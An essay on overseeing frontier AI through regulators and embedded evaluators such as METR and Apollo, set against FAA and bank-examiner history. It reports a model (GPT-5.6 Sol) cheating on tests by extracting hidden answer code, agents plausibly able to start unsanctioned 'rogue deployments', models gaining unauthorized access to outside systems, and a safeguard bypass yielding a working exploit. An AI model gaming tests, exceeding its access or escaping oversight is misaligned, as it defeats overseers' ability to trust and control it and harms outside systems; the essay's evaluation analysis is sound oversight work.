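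Delegation only partly explains the FAA's failures on the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day, while the FAA took three days. By then the FAA had the information and the legal power to act, but it still hesitated to ground an important American product.

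Congress tightened the system in December 2020, and the FAA must now approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day and later capped Boeing's production. Still, major US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. The FAA model has probably saved many lives, partly because investigators study every accident and can compare it with data from millions of safe flights. An AI agency would start without a record of investigated accidents or data on safe operation.

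Like the FAA, an AI agency would be under pressure to delegate because companies employ most of the experts. If it delegated, the developer's staff would often know about a late change to the system before the agency did. Requiring developers to report any change that affects the safety case would help, as would having the agency run some of its own tests on the final version.

### The restriction of Anthropic's models in June 2026

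The FAA was slow to use a power that Congress had given it, but in June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quickly used one that Congress had designed for something else. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he placed both models under export controls, which TechCentral describes as a legal regime built for physical goods. Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide overnight.

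Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote a working attack. Anthropic argued that its rivals' weaker models could do the same. The company got its models back after about two and a half weeks of talks. It said there had been no rules or protocol for those talks. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

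It is hard to say whether the restriction was justified. A safeguard that fails when someone asks for help fixing code is a real weakness, and the government could have acted too late if it had waited for proof of harm. But no independent body tested Anthropic's claim about rival models. The safety claim and the objection to it went into a private negotiation, without a public ruling that other developers could learn from.

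ARI's plan includes an emergency power that would have handled the case better. A named official could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The government would have had to show a judge within three days why Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. Hassabis's plan would offer a published test before release. However, neither a FINRA for AI nor a new agency would stop a president from using export controls again unless Congress also limited that power.

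### Whom the regulator answers to

The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes the choice between the two models less important. Congress had protected the heads of some agencies from dismissal without good cause. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. An AI agency would answer to it directly, and a FINRA for AI would answer to it through whichever agency supervised it. Treasury's version would have reported to a Treasury official.

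Gadinis suggests copying accounting instead. In 1973 accountants' organizations set up a private committee in London to write international standards. It had little independence until the SEC made reform a condition of recognizing its rules. From 2001 its members worked full-time, gave up their firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a board of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to it, but not the content of its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. Gadinis wants a similar body to write requirements for AI developers, with auditors checking compliance.

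This is an attractive way to protect expert judgment from companies and politicians. But the reform happened because a government regulator insisted on it, and the standards bind companies because governments require them. A private AI standard would need the same support from a state, the EU or Congress.

Courts can protect a developer from a president who blocks its model without good reason, since the developer has lost money and can sue. They offer much less protection when an agency approves a dangerous model to please the president, because the people at risk would usually lack standing to sue. A permanent public opponent with a right to sue, like the one suggested for AI courts, would help correct this. A rule that examiners publish a summary of their findings before the agency head decides would also help.

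## Evaluators working inside AI companies: METR at Anthropic and OpenAI's assessors

The White House Accord asks each company to hire an external auditor, but auditors normally see only what they know to ask for. An embedded evaluator can find problems that outsiders would not have thought to ask about. Anthropic let in the first such team in October 2026, and OpenAI announced a more limited version in November. No law requires either arrangement, so the evaluators' rights come from contracts.

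METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the most experience of this work. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in late 2023. METR has since worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

### How METR's access grew

In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Besides the published evidence, METR saw internal material, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.

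A larger pilot followed in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asks whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The process had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
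2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information and not for approval.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly resistant to security measures.

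None of the four companies could veto the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier agreements, but each could remove its own information. In a redaction statement at the start of the report, METR wrote that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR made that judgment itself, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

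The companies could also leave the pilot silently before approving any disclosure. Suppose 20 companies join a similar study, six have a serious problem, and three of those six withdraw after reading their private reports. The public report would then show a serious problem at three of 17 companies, or 18 percent, instead of the true 30 percent. There is no sign that a fifth company left METR's pilot, but readers would not have known if one had. Publishing the names of all participants at the start would reveal any withdrawals.

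OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Under a standard confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's freedom to publish therefore depended on what each company would sign, and did not grow steadily.

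The Sol evaluation also showed how little an outsider can learn by testing a finished model. METR normally estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

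METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. A later model with less observed misbehavior might only have learned to hide it, and METR wrote that checking this takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims that Anthropic did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

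Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a much weaker endorsement than it first appears, because a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities stops holding as the models improve.

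The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback. Still, a reviewer who knows the company holds a veto may write more cautiously, and readers can't tell whether this happened.

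METR had far more access for two documents it published on November 5. Anthropic showed it benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and let it interview researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company would probably not have chosen to publish that, so its publication is some evidence that METR can disagree with its host in public.

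The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's agreement allowed it to say so, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

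Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, though it also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. The bigger difficulty is that METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading without anyone publishing the evidence.

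### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its embedded team on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. The negotiations had apparently been difficult. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On October 14, METR had publicly called for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits.

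Anthropic set up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has access like an employee's.

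OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR studies alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire analyzes the internals of models during training. This analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an independent judge, although it will also publish findings.

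Apollo has published the most detailed terms, so its arrangement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Length | Unclear | Four months |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about models subverting their developers' control |
| Access | Office space, company computers and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, code and records that bear on the claims |
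| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to employees | As with a colleague, outside the restricted categories | People OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
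| Delay | No such right reported | OpenAI may request one |
| Veto | None | None over conclusions, but limits on using what employees say |

METR can say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavorable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). That promise is hard to enforce, because almost anything unfavorable about a frontier model can also count as confidential.

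Apollo's most serious restriction is probably the rule about employees. According to the extracts in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but an employee's account is sometimes the only evidence that managers ignored a warning.

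Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers complained that OpenAI's program falls short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

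The criticism seems fair when measured against Altman's promise. But a narrow assignment lets readers check whether the assessor completed it. Apollo must address four stated claims, such as that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and list the questions it could not assess. METR's wider role at Anthropic gives it more chances to find something unexpected, but makes it harder for outsiders to notice what it never examined.

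It is unclear whether either company pays its embedded evaluators, or how much notice Anthropic would have to give METR to end the arrangement. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Ending a contract would attract bad publicity, but OpenAI could decline to renew a four-month pilot without explaining why.

### The comparison with bank examiners

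Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom US regulators station inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that regulators do this to spot dangers early, because a large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. Anthropic acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

Federal bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. They can inspect any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives. METR can only ask for information. If Anthropic refused a request or ignored a warning, METR could publish a complaint or leave.

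Bank supervisors normally keep their findings and ratings secret, so the public learned about the 31 unresolved warnings at Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. METR can publish a warning while there is still time to act on it, but somebody outside the company has to act. California's proposal to send verifiers' full findings to state regulators would help, because a regulator could read the evidence that Anthropic removes from the public version.

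Size is another difference. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He has a point about volume. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Six people could read only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to rely on automated searches, and perhaps on the company's own models to run them.

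But the same episode shows that preparing material for a small outside team can uncover problems before the team reads anything. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first scan had missed, and they contained a fourth incident.

### Do resident examiners get captured?

An examiner who spends years in a bank's offices may start to see things as the bank does. In 2002, for example, the lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington left his agency to become an executive at the bank. Senate investigators later found that he had acted more like an advocate for Riggs than its regulator. Congress responded in 2004 by barring senior examiners from paid work at a bank for a year after they stop examining it.

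In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. He described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. She lost her job in 2012 and said this was for refusing to change a critical finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

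Examiners can also miss a danger without being captured. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners from one agency on site in 2012, when its traders lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio of complex bets. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the portfolio out of its regular reports to the agency. METR could likewise miss a danger if nobody told it about a training run.

These cases show that capture happens, but not how often, because examiners who do the job well are rarely the subject of reports. The statistical evidence is more encouraging. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that banks that received more attention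 from Federal Reserve supervisors were less risky and did not grow more slowly. Neither study tests whether examiners should work inside the bank, but both suggest that close supervision does more good than harm.

Bank regulators reduce the danger by moving lead examiners to another bank every few years and by having staff outside the bank review their work. Rotation would be hard for METR for the same reasons it is hard to assign AI assessors at random.

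Anthropic's terms also make outside review difficult. To protect Anthropic's secrets, they bar even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's material. Colleagues who can't see the evidence are less able to notice if the team becomes too friendly with Anthropic. A small review group at METR, cleared to read everything but based outside Anthropic, would reduce that risk without spreading the secrets much further. A one-year ban on evaluators taking jobs at the developer would also help.

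### Money, access and people

METR is under less financial pressure than the auditors in earlier examples because it relies mainly on donations. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. Losing one developer's goodwill would not bankrupt it. It is not entirely independent of developers, though, because they give it credits for running their models.

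METR depends on developers much more for access than for money. In the Frontier Risk Report, it was unusually open about the effects of this dependence. METR said that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the pilot, including the option to leave silently, and which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

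METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim can be good practice. But these admissions come from a well-funded evaluator with a strong reputation, so a smaller organization would probably concede more. They also support what METR's Rif Saurous told California senators about "soft pressure" on auditors.

METR's bargaining position has probably improved since the summer. After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly promised embedded evaluators, and losing METR, the best-known one, would be embarrassing. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make it keener to have a respected evaluator inside the company but more nervous about what that evaluator publishes.

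The shortage of qualified people makes this harder. METR now works inside Anthropic, assesses OpenAI, partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Apollo judges OpenAI's claims and has also done joint research with the company. None of this is improper, but if METR has a blind spot, two developers and two public bodies could share it.

Concentration also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic says it withholds details of model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it.

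### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety and alignment teams, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation.

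Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ. Korbak wrote that a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he added that talking to METR "was my job". Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get it removed.

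OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns, and shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the former employees' call to keep working with outside researchers.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published details of the violations. A company has to be able to fire people who leak secrets, and an employee who works closely with an evaluator has many opportunities to share too much. But giving a reason only verbally, to someone whose job was to talk to METR, is a poor way to enforce a policy that other employees need to understand.

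The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. In late October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors. The effect on other employees is harder to measure. Whatever the real reasons for the dismissals, staff have now heard two former colleagues say they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators, and some will probably say less to evaluators as a result.

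Employees on OpenAI's approved list can point to written permission, which Korbak apparently could not do. But OpenAI controls the list, so it can leave out the people with the most to say.

Federal law forbids banks from firing employees for giving regulators information about possible violations, so bank examiners do not face quite the same problem. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who take serious concerns to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not those who take them to an outside evaluator. Until the law changes, a developer could put similar protection into its contract with the evaluator. The contract could state what employees may share, let any of them contact the evaluator in confidence, and require the company to give the evaluator written reasons before it punishes anyone over such a conversation.
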